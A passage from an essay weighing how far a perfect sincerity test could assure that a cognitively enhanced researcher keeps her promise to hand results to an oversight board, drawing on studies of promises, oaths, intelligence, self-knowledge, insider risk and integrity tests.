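The evidence on resisting temptation is less encouraging than the evidence on people who never intended to exercise. Conner and Norman report that experiments that change people's attitudes affect conduct more when the aim is to increase a behavior than to reduce it, and they think cutting down is probably harder. Jekauc and colleagues cite research on people trying to smoke less, in which how much someone smoked on a given day was closely linked to both their intention and their craving that day. An examiner who detected a sincere intention in the morning could not have known from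 it how strong the craving would be by night.

Smokers are a poor model for most loyal employees, who are rarely tempted to leak secrets. Similarly, most people don't need resolve to avoid shoplifting because they are hardly ever tempted to do it. Ruth might be in the same position for years. She would be more like the smoker if she faced a temptation that returned every day, and having sole access to a design that she wants to keep from a reckless government could become one.

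The board can change which kind of case Ruth is in by having results sent to it automatically. She could then no longer withhold a result just by going home without sending it. She would have to interfere with the system, which requires an intention and leaves traces, and an examiner could ask her about it. Forgetting, dithering and overwork would then help the board, because the results would still reach it.

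### Promises and oaths

A candidate who passes the test has usually both formed an intention and promised other people that she will keep it. Several experiments show that making a promise changes what people do.

The economists Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg tested this in *Promises and Partnership* (2006) with a game between two strangers. The first player could end the game, giving each of them $5, or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player could take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave the first a five-in-six chance of $12. A first player who got nothing couldn't tell whether her partner had taken the $14 or she had lost the roll. Someone who cared only about money would take the $14 whatever he had said earlier.

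When the players couldn't communicate, 44% of the second players chose the option that was fairer to their partner. When the second players could first send a written message, many of them promised to be fair, and the share who chose the fairer option rose to 67%. Nobody could enforce the promises or find out for certain who had broken them.

Charness and Dufwenberg thought that people kept their promises because they would feel guilty about disappointing someone who expected them to. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008), Christoph Vanberg tested the rival explanation that people care about keeping their own word. He let pairs of players exchange messages, then gave half of the players a new partner. Only the players who had to decide knew about the swap, and they could read what someone else had promised their new partner. The new partners therefore expected just as much as if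 they had still been dealing with the person who made the promise.

Roughly three quarters of the players who had made a promise acted fairly towards the partner they had made it to. Only a little over half did so when their partner had instead received a promise from someone else. The partners' expectations were the same in both cases, so the difference seems to come from people wanting to keep their own promises.

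Six years after Ruth made her promise, some of the board's members will have left. Their successors will expect her to hand over the file, but she won't have promised them anything. If people are like Vanberg's players, these expectations will influence her less than a promise to the new members would. She could make the same promise to each new member on the day they join, which would take almost no effort. It might also help to make the promise to the public the board represents, because board turnover wouldn't change whom she had promised.

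Some players in these experiments presumably lied, promising to be fair only so that their partner would trust them, and a perfect detector would have caught them before the game began. So sincere promisers probably kept their word more often than the overall figures suggest. But breaking a promise gained the players only $4, and they made their choice soon after giving their word.

*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test, this one of honesty oaths. In it, 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played an online game in which they could earn more by evading a tax. Some first took one of 21 oaths that 44 researchers had proposed, evaluated and selected, while others took none. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance by a statistically significant 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

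Eleven of the oaths therefore made no clear difference, although experts had chosen all of them. Zickfeld and colleagues also asked experts and laypeople to predict which oaths would work best. Neither group picked the most effective ones, though the experts came closer. Selectors who write a solemn pledge for Ruth may not be able to tell an effective wording from a useless one. They could first test several versions on other people, in a game where players earn more by breaking the pledge.

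Participants in this experiment took their oaths before a short game in which they could cheat. Ruth's pledge would have to work years later, when she may barely remember the words. The board could ask her to take it again on the morning of the vote. According to the BPS Research Digest, Zickfeld and colleagues recommend oaths as a low-key and inexpensive way to reduce dishonesty, and add that audits or punishment might also be effective in some settings. A board that could still use audits or punishment would have no reason to rely on the oath alone.

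## Whether enhancement makes commitments more or less stable

So far Ruth's enhancement has mattered mainly because it made her indispensable to the board. It would also change the mind that made the promise. People who have thought about this disagree over whether a much more intelligent person would be more likely to keep a promise, and there is very little direct evidence.

### Ordinary motives with more ability

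On the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhanced people wouldn't pose a major "human alignment" problem. They argue that an AI may have very different thinking and drives from people, even if it is trained to sound human, while a modestly enhanced person would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. She would also need only enough intelligence to work out how to build a safe superintelligence, so she wouldn't have to stay sane while growing into a mind millions of times larger.

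They do expect the ordinary problem that people who act for others sometimes serve themselves, and they say it matters much more in a group building superintelligence. They think the precautions they propose, such as slow enhancement, would make it manageable.

More intelligence might even help. Yudkowsky and Soares note that scientists cling to their theories until reality contradicts them repeatedly, and sometimes even then. They see this as a shortage of care and self-awareness that is less severe in some people than in others. Enhanced researchers might still make many mistakes, but they wouldn't be systematically overconfident or underconfident in unfamiliar fields. If the same were true of their beliefs about themselves, Ruth would notice when she was collecting only flattering evidence about her loyalty.

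That is a big assumption. A physicist learns that she was overconfident when an experiment contradicts her prediction, but Ruth gets no such correction about what she would do as the only person who understands the design until she is in that position.

People with "ordinary human motives" also break promises. The students who took their followers' money in the Swiss experiments had such motives, and so did the presidents who rewrote their constitutions. Yudkowsky and Soares are comparing an enhanced person with an AI that nobody understands, and she may well be the safer choice. But if they are right that her motives would stay the same, the selectors should expect her to break promises for the same reasons as other people, and to be much better at getting away with it.

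### Watching one's own values

The forum post *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* makes a stronger claim, that people can control how their values change because they can observe their own minds. The more intelligent and introspective they are, and the more they know about neuroscience and evolutionary psychology, the better they should be at it. The post considers enhancement by a brain–computer interface, in which software that learns does part of the thinking. It suggests that the software should regularly translate its intermediate results back into brain signals, so that the person can still notice what is happening in her head.

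The post concedes that most people are bad at keeping their values stable, for example when they have just gained power, and that most don't try. Its writer has no good answer yet to which software could greatly increase intelligence while preserving introspection. Knowing what one would like to value isn't enough either. Someone with severe depression can say that she wants to enjoy the things she used to enjoy and still be unable to. The post also describes a patient who found that an electrode in her brain gave her sexual pleasure and pressed its button until she was neglecting everything else.

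Traps of that kind worry the post's writer less than they might, because a person who only presses a button is no danger to anybody. A loss of concern for outsiders is more worrying, because the person would be just as capable. For Ruth, outsiders would include the board and nearly everyone it represents.

The post also uses "value stability" to mean roughly a readiness to carry out a "pivotal act", a drastic step that ends the danger from AI, and then to leave humanity time to work out what it values with as little interference as possible. This is different from loyalty, and Ruth might count as perfectly stable if she kept the file because she was sure the reckless government would ruin everyone's future. Introspection could help her stay true to what she cares about most, but that may never have been deferring to the board.

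A reader's comment under the post addresses this gap. The commenter guesses that if such a scheme succeeded, it would usually be because somebody kept a specific promise. General kindness could turn into a moral theory that permits replacing existing people with better or happier beings. The commenter therefore looks for people who have kept promises that required great sacrifice when they expected no reward. The post's writer agrees that this matters but admits having no principled way to select for it.

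The commenter also asks how couples stay committed while both partners change, but notes that couples grow together, whereas an enhanced person grows away from the people she has promised to care about. She has to keep caring about them even when they can no longer keep up with her work. Ruth might remain fond of the board's members but, like an adult with an elderly teacher, no longer give their instructions much weight.

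### More capable but not wiser

Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* collects the opposite arguments. He thinks society would lack experience with extremely intelligent people, so others would be worse at teaching them values, finding them friends and understanding what they were doing. Such people might also decide that the world isn't sane enough to be left alone. Being the most intelligent people around might make them less open to correction and overconfident, including about when it is acceptable to break a norm.

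Some of this could be true of candidates before they are enhanced. There are good reasons to be cautious about enhancement, so the people who volunteer for it may be unusually reckless or scornful of rules. Selectors would then be choosing from people who are worse than average at deferring, and a sincerity test wouldn't screen out those who honestly believe that they defer when it matters.

His most general argument is that enhancement would probably target IQ, because IQ is easy to measure and it is hard to increase something one can't measure. His definition of intelligence leaves out kindness, conscientiousness and control of one's emotions, and nobody has a test for wisdom as good as the tests for IQ. He imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. She won't do much harm if she also gains an adult's self-control, but without it the result is a disaster.

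The analogy partly fits Ruth's case. She already has an adult's self-control, but self-control that was enough for the temptations of an ordinary biologist may not be enough for those of the only person who understands the design.

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* predicts that several enhanced people would be safer than one, because the others could notice if one of them drifted in a strange direction. But Benson-Tilsen worries that an early group would become a close community whose members made the same mistakes and checked each other less. Both could be right about different groups. A team whose members were enhanced together and talked mostly to each other would be poor at catching a shared error, so the project would need some unenhanced members who still had a say.

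Benson-Tilsen offers all of this as objections to test, and only some of them seriously concern him. In the companion essay, *HIA and X-risk part 1*, he concludes that enhancement would probably make an AI catastrophe less likely. One of his reasons is the "reversal test". If making people less intelligent wouldn't make the world safer, and the present level is unlikely to be exactly the best one, then more intelligence would probably help.

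The test is less reassuring about loyalty. A less intelligent Ruth would quite possibly be more likely to hand over the file, since the board could replace her and she would be worse at finding reasons for an exception. That doesn't refute Benson-Tilsen, who is asking about the danger from AI, not whether enhanced people keep their promises. A group of brilliant people could reduce that danger and still be less obedient than the people they replaced.

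He accepts that very intelligent people can deceive themselves, but he thinks this gets harder as the consequences become nearer and more concrete. Few people jump off a roof because they sincerely believe they can fly. How near a danger feels depends partly on how well someone understands it. People recoil from a needle that has just been in someone with HIV, even though the virus is invisible, because they know what it could do to them. A more intelligent person understands more, so more dangers should feel real to her.

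If he is right, Ruth's intelligence would make the consequences of her choice more vivid, but it isn't clear which ones. On the day of the vote she might picture in detail the war that a reckless government would start with her design. The harm of letting one unelected biologist overrule everybody is more abstract. She could feel that harm just as strongly if she had thought about it as much, but she has spent six years thinking about the design.

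### Promising for a person one hasn't met

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason to doubt any forecast of this kind. Some experiences teach people what they couldn't have learned in any other way, such as what a durian tastes like. Some also change what people care about. Paul calls an experience transformative if it does both. Her main real example is becoming a parent. In her invented example, you have the chance to become a vampire, and all your friends who have done so say that it is wonderful but that you can't understand it until you are one.

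According to Paul, this is a problem for the usual account of rational choice, on which a person works out how good each outcome would be for her and picks the best. She can't work out how good being a vampire would be, because she doesn't know what it is like. She can't rely on her friends' reports either, since they are judging with a vampire's tastes, which she may not want. Paul thinks people can still choose sensibly in such cases by asking whether they want to discover a new kind of life and the preferences that come with it.

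A large gain in intelligence might well be transformative in her sense. The first enhanced people would probably say they were glad to have done it and that their loyalties were intact. A perfect lie detector would confirm that they meant it, but like the vampires, they would be describing loyalty as they now understood it.

In *Transformative Experience and Decision Theory* (2015), Richard Pettigrew replies to Paul that a chooser can treat her own future values as one more thing she is unsure about. Somebody who can't imagine being a parent can still find out how similar people felt once they were parents, and use that to estimate how likely she is to feel the same way. The reply works better for parents than for Ruth, because there are billions of parents and nobody has yet had an IQ gain of 40 points. After enhancing 20 people, selectors would have a record to consult, but they would learn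 little from it if those people had not yet been tempted.

A promise is in one way easier to make than a choice about how to live. Ruth can know what sending a file to the board involves without knowing what enhancement feels like. Similarly, couples about to adopt promise to bring up the child, and nobody thinks the promise is empty because they don't yet know what being parents is like. They are promising to do certain things whatever they come to feel.

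But the promise binds Ruth in practice only if she still regards it as hers. A child of seven may promise never to leave home. She means it and would pass the test, but no sensible parent would hold her to it at 25, because she didn't understand what she was promising. An enhanced Ruth could come to see her earlier promise the same way. She would have a better excuse than Parfit's landowner, who only grew older, because she would understand things her former self couldn't.

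Parents let the child off partly because nobody depended on her staying, but the selectors gave Ruth the enhancement because of her promise, which she made to protect other people from whoever she turned into. She had been told that she might one day find excellent reasons to break it. If she accepted that at the time, those reasons don't excuse her, because the promise was meant to hold even if she found them.

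Whether an enhanced person would accept this answer is a psychological question. The players in Vanberg's experiment kept their own promises more often than they honoured promises that other people had made. If Ruth felt that a different, more naive woman had made the promise six years earlier, she might treat it as somebody else's. Asking her to promise again after the enhancement would help, because the new promise would come from the person who had to keep it. But by then the selectors could no longer turn her away if she refused.

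People enhanced as embryos would avoid the problem because they would have grown up with their intelligence, so enhancement would not change them after they made a promise.

### Whether cleverer people know themselves better

Researchers can already partly test the optimists' hope that enhanced people would notice their own rationalising, because some people are much more intelligent than others. The usual measure is the bias blind spot, the tendency to think oneself less prone to biases than other people.

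Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012) found, in *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, that people with higher cognitive ability did not have a smaller blind spot, and if anything had a slightly larger one. They could reasonably have seen themselves as less biased than others if that were true, but their performance on tests of the biases was generally unrelated to their ability or to the size of their blind spot. The researchers relied on self-reported admission-test scores, which may be wrong or inflated. In 2015 Scopelliti, Morewedge, McCormick and colleagues published a blind-spot questionnaire that measures something distinct from intelligence. Results on it were unrelated to verbal scores and had a small negative relation to mathematical scores.

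Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, gave participants a short ability test instead. In two experiments with a total of 1,057 people, participants who scored higher again had slightly larger blind spots. The correlation was 0.20 both times, so ability accounted for about 4% of the variation in blind spot size.

In their second experiment, Mandel and colleagues also tested participants for six biases, to compare what people said about themselves with what they did. More able participants were less prone to three of them: letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate, judging a decision by how it turned out, and judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. They were no less prone to the self-serving bias, which is the tendency to take credit for successes and blame failures on something else. Of the six, this bias is the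 most worrying in a person who has to judge her own loyalty. But the experiment tested each bias with only one question, so it could have missed a modest difference.

The blind spot may not be a failure of self-knowledge. In these studies the researchers tell participants that people in general have a certain bias, then ask how much the average person has it and how much they have it themselves. Participants who believe the researchers will give the average person a high rating. But the description gives them no information about their own bias, so they can rate themselves lower. Mandel and colleagues think this explains much of the effect. If so, the larger blind spot of more able people may show only that they took more notice of what they had read.

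Research on myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in favour of what one already believes, is consistent with West's result. Studies of university students have found almost no link between this bias and intelligence, though students vary less in ability than the whole population, which makes any link harder to find.

Psychologists have also studied how well people can tell which of their own answers are right. *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* reports that people who did better on a knowledge test were also better at this, with more confidence when they were correct and less when they were wrong. That supports Yudkowsky and Soares. But *Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence* found no correlation between people's scores and the accuracy of their self-monitoring, in either general knowledge or a memory task. People who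 monitored themselves well in one task did tend to do so in the other (a correlation of 0.40).

If self-monitoring is partly a separate skill, raising someone's intelligence may not improve it much. Selectors could measure it separately and prefer candidates who already have it. But they would be measuring how well candidates judge their answers to questions with known answers, and there is no known answer to what Ruth would do with the file.

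### Truck drivers and their promises

Better evidence for the optimists comes from an American trucking company. In *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009) tested 1,066 trainee drivers on reasoning, arithmetic and planning, had them make choices for real money, and then tracked how long they stayed.

Trainees who scored higher on a reasoning test made more consistent choices. One set of questions offered a lottery or a fixed sum, with the sum rising each time. It makes sense to switch from the lottery to the sum once, but not to switch back. Trainees in the top quarter on the test were about 25% more likely to be consistent on these questions than those in the bottom quarter, and about 15% more likely when choosing between earlier and later payments.

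Abler trainees were also more patient. Burks and colleagues used a formula with two numbers. The first is the share of its value to a person that a reward keeps when it isn't immediate, and the second is the share it keeps with each further delay. The woman in the earlier example, who planned to wait for £100 and then took £60, has a first number of one half. Abler trainees had a first number closer to 1, so they should abandon fewer of their own plans.

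The company lent trainees the cost of their training, forgave the loan after a year's service, and demanded full repayment from anyone who left sooner. More than half left within the year anyway. Trainees in the top quarter for reasoning were about twice as likely to stay for the first six months as those in the bottom quarter. Part of the difference came from planning ability, which the researchers measured with a game that players win by reasoning backwards from the end. They suggest that more able people were better at foreseeing whether they could stand the long hours and the weeks away from home. If so, those trainees were better at predicting their own behavior, which is the step in Ruth's case that a lie detector can't check.

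Staying was in the trainees' own interest, though, because the loan made leaving expensive. The study shows that more able people are better at acting in their long-term interest, but keeping her promise may one day stop being in Ruth's interest.

The same study included a game in which one player could send $5 to a partner. The experimenters doubled the money, and the partner could then send some back, also doubled. Abler partners returned more than others did to someone who had trusted them, and less to someone who had sent nothing. This is much like the conduct of Gauthier's constrained maximisers, who cooperate with people who cooperate. It suggests that greater ability would make Ruth more cooperative with a board that treats her well, and less cooperative with one that she thinks has let her down.

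Later research on ability and leaving jobs is more mixed. *Cognitive Ability and Employee Mobility*, by Khashabi, Kretschmer and colleagues, found with Swedish data that abler people change employers less. Maltarich, Nyberg and Reilly (2010) used a long-running American survey of nearly 13,000 people who, according to UConn Today, had taken the US military's intelligence test when they were between 14 and 22. In simple jobs, abler workers were less likely to leave. In mentally demanding jobs, the ablest and the least able were both more likely to leave than those in the middle. One plausible explanation is that the ablest people in demanding jobs get the best offers from elsewhere. That explanation would apply to Ruth, who would be the ablest person in the most demanding job in the world.

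### Far outside the range

A 40-point gain in IQ is about the gap between the average person in the top quarter of the population and the average person in the bottom quarter. Comparisons like those among the truck drivers therefore span roughly the right number of points, but at too low a level. If IQ follows a bell curve with an average of 100, about one person in 740 scores above 145, so a group of 1,066 ordinary people would include one or two. Someone who started at 145 and gained 40 points would reach a level that perhaps 60 people in the world reach on the same curve. No IQ test can measure that level reliably, and the curve may not hold there.

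Even within the range of intelligence studied, intelligence is a weak predictor of whether any one person will stay. Its correlation with staying at the trucking company for six months was 0.18, so it accounted for about 3% of the differences between trainees. Applying this weak trend to a person like Ruth would mean extending it far beyond the data. Maltarich's result shows that the trend can change direction even within the observed range. A researcher who had looked only at workers of low and middling ability in demanding jobs would have wrongly predicted that the most able workers would be the most likely to stay.

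Being more intelligent is also different from becoming more intelligent. The abler trainees had been that way all their lives and had decades to learn how far to trust their own judgement. A surgeon or an implant might give Ruth the ability in a year. She would then have to acquire the habits that usually develop alongside high intelligence while already doing the work.

Slow enhancement would give selectors evidence that no study of ordinary people can provide. They could raise Ruth's intelligence by ten points, wait a couple of years, and see whether she still sent awkward results to the board and still changed her mind when her colleagues were right. The commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* proposes something similar for minds that run on computers, which is to keep an earlier version that can examine the new one and reverse the change. The nearest equivalent with people would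 be to keep some of Ruth's colleagues a step behind her and let them decide whether she gets the next one. Selectors would then learn something from each step about the following one, as long as somebody could still refuse it, but they would learn least about the step after which nobody could refuse.

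## How much a passed sincerity test should raise trust

Whenever the selectors decide whether to let Ruth advance, a passed test is part of their evidence. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much it should count.

### A thousand candidates

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for enhancement. Of these, 200 are lying about their intentions and would all betray the project, and the detector removes every one of them. The other 800 are sincere. Suppose that 90% of the sincere candidates are right about themselves, that 80% of those stay committed through enhancement, power and the passing years, and that 80% of those who stay committed act on it when the time comes. The chance that a sincere candidate proves loyal is then

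0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576

which makes about 461 loyal people out of 800. Of the other 339, 80 were wrong about themselves from the start, 144 lost their commitment, and 115 kept it but didn't act on it.

A candidate picked at random before the test has a 46% chance (461 in 1,000) of being loyal. Among those who pass, the chance is 58%. Even though the detector makes no mistakes about sincerity, more than four in ten of those who pass would be disloyal to the board.

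How much a pass should raise trust depends on how many applicants are lying. If half were lying, a pass would raise the chance of loyalty from 29% to 58%. If only one in 50 were lying, it would raise the chance from 56% to 58%. Catching liars can never raise it above 58%, the rate among honest people.

The calculation also assumes that every liar would defect. Some people lie in interviews out of vanity or nerves but would still have kept their word for fear of prison. If 50 of the 200 liars were like this, the starting chance would be 51%, and the selectors would have turned away 50 people who would have been loyal.

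### How many traitors arrive as traitors

Evidence about ordinary workplaces suggests that few people who betray their employer were hiding that intention when they were hired. *An outsider's perspective on insider risk*, an article about the views of the security expert Paul Martin, cites a 2013 study by Britain's protective security authority in which 6% of insider incidents (those where someone misuses legitimate access) were deliberate infiltration. *Understanding insider threats* (2015), a leaflet from the same authority, NPSA, also warns employers about staff who joined with no malicious intent and whose loyalties changed later.

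In the invented case, liars made up 37% of the disloyal candidates (200 of 539). If they made up only 6%, there would be about 22 liars alongside the 800 sincere candidates. A pass would then raise the chance of loyalty by less than two percentage points, from about 56% to about 58%.

Selectors should probably expect more liars than that. Many employers already screen applicants, so incident counts leave out the infiltrators they turn away. Martin, who used to run the British authority, points out in CREST's security research podcast *In Pursuit of Insider Risk* that some high-level spies have worked undetected for decades. He thinks insiders backed by a foreign intelligence service will be especially good at hiding, so they are probably missing from the figures more often than disgruntled clerks are. This position is also a more valuable target than any ordinary job. Governments that would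 never bother to plant someone in a tax office might try hard to plant someone here, and a perfect detector would stop them.

### Why the three rates are hard to fill in

Multiplying the three rates gives the right answer if each describes only the people who passed the previous step. Nobody has rates like that for loyalty. Selectors would be more likely to multiply rates from three separate groups of people. That assumes the failures are independent, so that someone who is wrong about herself is as likely as anyone else to lose her commitment or to falter.

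If the failures are not independent, the result can change a lot. Suppose that 10% of candidates are wrong about themselves, 20% would lose their commitment and 20% would falter. If no candidate has more than one of these faults, 50% are loyal. If the faults all fall on the same fifth of candidates, 80% are loyal. People who are wrong about themselves may well be the ones who lose their commitment, so the true share could be higher than the 58% expected if the failures were independent.

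Research on exercise can't supply the rates for this calculation. One finding is that 53% of people who intend to exercise enough go on to do it, which would give 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.53 = 0.38. But the 53% already allows for people who changed their minds, so multiplying by a separate rate for persistence counts them twice. Skipping a run is also very different from betraying a project, and the true rates for loyalty might be much higher. They might also be lower, because someone who could gain control of a superintelligence by betraying a project faces a much stronger temptation than someone deciding whether to go for a run.

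### A team of ten

The project needs more than one researcher. If it hires ten of the 800 people who passed, it can expect about six to be loyal. The chance that all ten are loyal is 0.576 to the tenth power, or about 0.4%. If each of the three steps were 99% reliable, that chance would be about 74%. For it to reach 90%, each step would have to be about 99.65% reliable.

Whether the project needs all ten to be loyal depends on how it divides control. If any one of them could copy the design and sell it, one disloyal person could ruin the project. If releasing the design took all ten, one loyal person could stop a sale, and the chance that at least one is loyal is about 99.98%. But that rule would also let one person block a release that the board had ordered, as Ruth does. The project could avoid this by letting any one of the ten send the file to the board and requiring several of them to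 act together to send it anywhere else.

These figures assume that each person's loyalty is independent of the others', which could be wrong if all ten share an enhancement. Suppose the 80% for persistence means there is one chance in five that the procedure weakens everybody's commitment, perhaps by making people impatient with slower minds, rather than that one person in five loses her commitment. Each person's chance of being loyal is still 58%. Because their outcomes are now linked, the chance that all ten are loyal rises to about 3%. But the chance that all ten are disloyal, in which case a rule requiring ten signatures gives no protection, rises from about one in 5,000 to one in five.

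No test of individual candidates before enhancement could tell these two situations apart. Selectors could learn more by enhancing a few people first, and limit the damage by using more than one enhancement method, if more than one exists.

### Testing again

Repeating the test would solve much of this problem. The largest group of failures in the invented case is the 144 people who lost their commitment. With a perfect detector, an examiner could catch these changes of mind by asking each month whether the candidate still intends to hand over every result. If the board found and removed all 144 in time, 461 of the remaining 656 would be loyal, or 70%. The evidence about insiders supports repeated testing, because *An outsider's perspective on insider risk* reports that their intentions typically develop gradually, after hiring.

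How often the board should test depends on how long people wait between changing their minds and acting. Suppose it tests Ruth every 30 days, and she would act ten days after changing her mind. If she changes her mind on a random day, a test falls within those ten days one time in three. A test every ten days would always catch her. Testing at random, with one chance in 30 each day, would catch her slightly less often than testing every 30 days (29% of the time), but she couldn't put off thinking about a doubt until after the next test.

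If someone changes their mind when the opportunity arises, there is almost no time to test them. If the board's vote is what changes Ruth's mind, the board has one evening to catch her, and a monthly test has about a 1 in 60 chance of falling within those 12 hours. The board could test her right after the vote, but if only Ruth can send the file, it would just learn on Tuesday what it would otherwise have learned on Wednesday. The board also can't schedule tests around opportunities it doesn't know about, such as a breakthrough she makes alone at night.

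A change that the person hasn't noticed is harder still to detect. In the CREST podcast, the psychologist Rosalind Searle describes her team's research on high-security organisations, including a case of someone who became a major insider threat without necessarily being aware of what they were doing. She also describes how colleagues used humour to cope with an awkward co-worker and ended up giving them the identity of "007". The co-worker finally fitted in, but the joke unintentionally encouraged the behaviour everyone should have worried about. Someone like that could sincerely deny being a risk at every test. An examiner would do better to put the same detailed cases to Ruth each time and compare her answers over the years. She may not feel that she has changed, but the transcripts could show that in her first year she would have sent a disputed result to the board immediately, and that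 in her fourth she would "want to talk it through first".

Finally, Ruth may become powerful enough to refuse the test. She could say she is too busy this month, or that monthly questioning insults someone with her record. Her refusal would be a warning, but a board that can't replace her could do little about it. The board could make her access to the design expire unless she passes, but that would help only until she could rebuild the design from memory.

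The board's response to an honest doubt also matters. If people lose their jobs for admitting to a temptation, the test rewards those who convince themselves they have none. Martin thinks most early interventions should be about welfare rather than discipline, because personal troubles often push people towards betrayal. Under that approach, Ruth could say "I was tempted this month" and get help, or a second person to share the work.

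If someone passes a sincerity test every month, everyone else might also become less watchful. Searle's team found more collective excuse-making about misconduct in organisations that had formal codes of conduct. She suggests that having the document lets people feel they have dealt with the matter, although organisations with problems may be the ones that write codes. Informal ways of reporting concerns did more good. Martin's example of ignored warnings is Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people. The Army had just promoted him, even though he openly supported extremist beliefs and had sent alarming emails about martyrdom, signs that people could see without a lie detector.

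### Promises already kept

Other evidence could help where the detector can't. A commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* looks for a record of keeping promises that required sacrifice, with no reward in view. The post itself suggests looking for long careers spent helping others, skill at introspection, and good reports from friends and relatives.

A record shows what somebody did, and the condition about rewards excludes people who kept their word only to protect their reputations. But the most telling promises are those kept or broken when nobody was watching, and they leave no documents. A perfect detector would solve this problem, because an examiner could ask "Have you ever broken a serious promise because you thought nobody would find out?" and trust that the candidate was telling the truth as she remembered it.

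Even a perfect record of keeping promises leaves doubt about how reliable someone is. Suppose Ruth has made 20 promises that required a sacrifice and kept them all. Someone who keeps only 86% of such promises has about a 1 in 20 chance of doing the same, so Ruth's record doesn't rule out a rate that low. To show with the same confidence that she keeps at least 99%, she would have to keep about 300 in a row. Few people make that many in a lifetime, and most of the sacrifices would be only a weekend or some money.

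Few people have a record that strangers can inspect, either. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* describes being "pretty confident" about only one person, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and knowing of no one else who would be a good starting point.

### What friends and colleagues know

In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire had 165 people rate their own personalities and had four friends and up to four strangers rate each of them too. People were the best judges of their own anxiety. But friends were better judges of their intelligence and creativity, and strangers could spot extraverts as well as anyone, according to WashU's *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010).

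Vazire's explanation for the pattern is that other people struggle to judge a trait that is hard to see, such as anxiety, and people misjudge themselves when they badly want a particular answer, as they do about intelligence. She has written for the Association for Psychological Science that friends' ratings were often more flattering than people's own but put people in roughly the right order. Self-ratings on qualities such as intelligence had almost no relationship to reality.

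Loyalty under temptation is hard to judge because most people never face much temptation and everybody wants to be loyal. In a discussion hosted by the National Humanities Center (2010), Vazire's model is used to suggest that even friends have difficulty detecting traits of this kind, and that very close others are probably the best judges. For Ruth, that would mean her husband, if she has one, rather than her head of department. A detector would stop him from lying for her, but his love for her could still bias his judgment.

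Friends' judgements predict some conduct. *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, from the textbook publisher W. W. Norton, describes a 1996 study in which close acquaintances' judgements predicted people's behaviour better than their own in nearly every comparison. The behaviours included talking a lot, starting jokes and being assertive in the laboratory.

Moral conduct has turned out to be harder to judge. Vazire planned to test this by having people wear a small recorder that captures snippets of their day. In a project report published by Grantome, she predicted that people close to someone would judge behaviour such as bragging better than the person would. *Self- and Other-Knowledge of Everyday Moral Behaviors* (Bollich, 2016), a doctoral thesis that Vazire co-supervised, used the same kind of recorder. 216 students rated their own moral behaviour, 982 of their peers rated them confidentially,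 and trained assistants listened to several days of recordings for behaviour such as expressing gratitude or sympathy. The students' and peers' ratings agreed moderately well with each other, but neither matched the recordings well.

Agreement between a person and her friends confirms less than selectors would naturally assume. *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character* found that people who knew each other well could judge each other's honesty and proneness to guilt with reasonable accuracy, but it measured accuracy by whether their ratings matched the other person's own. Bollich's study of students shows that a person and her friends can be wrong about her in the same way. However, a few days of sound recordings pick up thanks and sympathy, not whether somebody keeps a secret, so the friends could still be right about traits like that.

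Selectors should therefore ask friends and colleagues about events rather than opinions. While the detector is running, "Has she ever taken credit for your work?" is a more useful question than "Is she honest?" Colleagues often notice things they never report, so an examiner could also ask about those.

### Questionnaires about honesty

Psychologists have measured the predictive value of honesty questionnaires more thoroughly than that of any other evidence here. The trait closest to loyalty is Honesty-Humility, which combines sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. *The correlation of honesty-humility and learning goals with academic cheating* defines it as a tendency to be fair and genuine, and to cooperate with people even when one could exploit them without retaliation.

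People who score higher tend to cheat less in experiments. *Who lies?* reanalysed 16 studies of this link, and *Does moral commitment predict resistance to corruption?* describes the effect found in a large reanalysis as medium to large. The link does not appear in every experiment. Among 366 people in *Memory‐Based Deception Detection*, those who chose to cheat scored 3.18 on average and those who played fair scored 3.30, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

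One result bears closely on Ruth, whose reason for breaking her promise is unselfish. *Cheating to benefit others* (Thielmann, 2023) reports two online studies, with 775 people in Germany and 737 in Britain, in which participants could lie to earn money for themselves, another participant, or a charity. People with high scores lied less even when the money went to a good cause. Selecting for this trait might therefore favour people who would send the file to a government they distrust. However, the stakes of a small charity payment are very different from those of a war.

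These questionnaires rely on what people say about themselves. A perfect detector would stop candidates from faking their answers, but they would still overrate themselves. *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* reports that people do this more about moral qualities such as honesty than about other qualities. *Being good to look good* cites a review of 111 studies that found only a weak link between how central people say morality is to them and how morally they behave. It also cites a finding that people who say morality is central to them tend to claim more integrity in public but don't tend to act with more of it in private.

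Employers use similar questionnaires, called integrity tests, to screen out applicants who might steal or skip work, and the evidence about these tests comes from real jobs. *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993) pooled 665 results and estimated a correlation of 0.41 between test scores and supervisors' ratings of job performance. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) used stricter criteria on 104 studies and found much weaker links. For job performance, the correlation was 0.27 in studies by the tests' publishers and 0.12 in studies by others. For misconduct, it was 0.42 when workers reported their own, 0.11 when other people reported it, and 0.15 in employers' records.

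In *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well* (2012), Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran objected that the newer review covered only part of the evidence and counted questionnaires that weren't integrity tests. Van Iddekinge and colleagues replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30% of the studies they could obtain from the older review met their standards.

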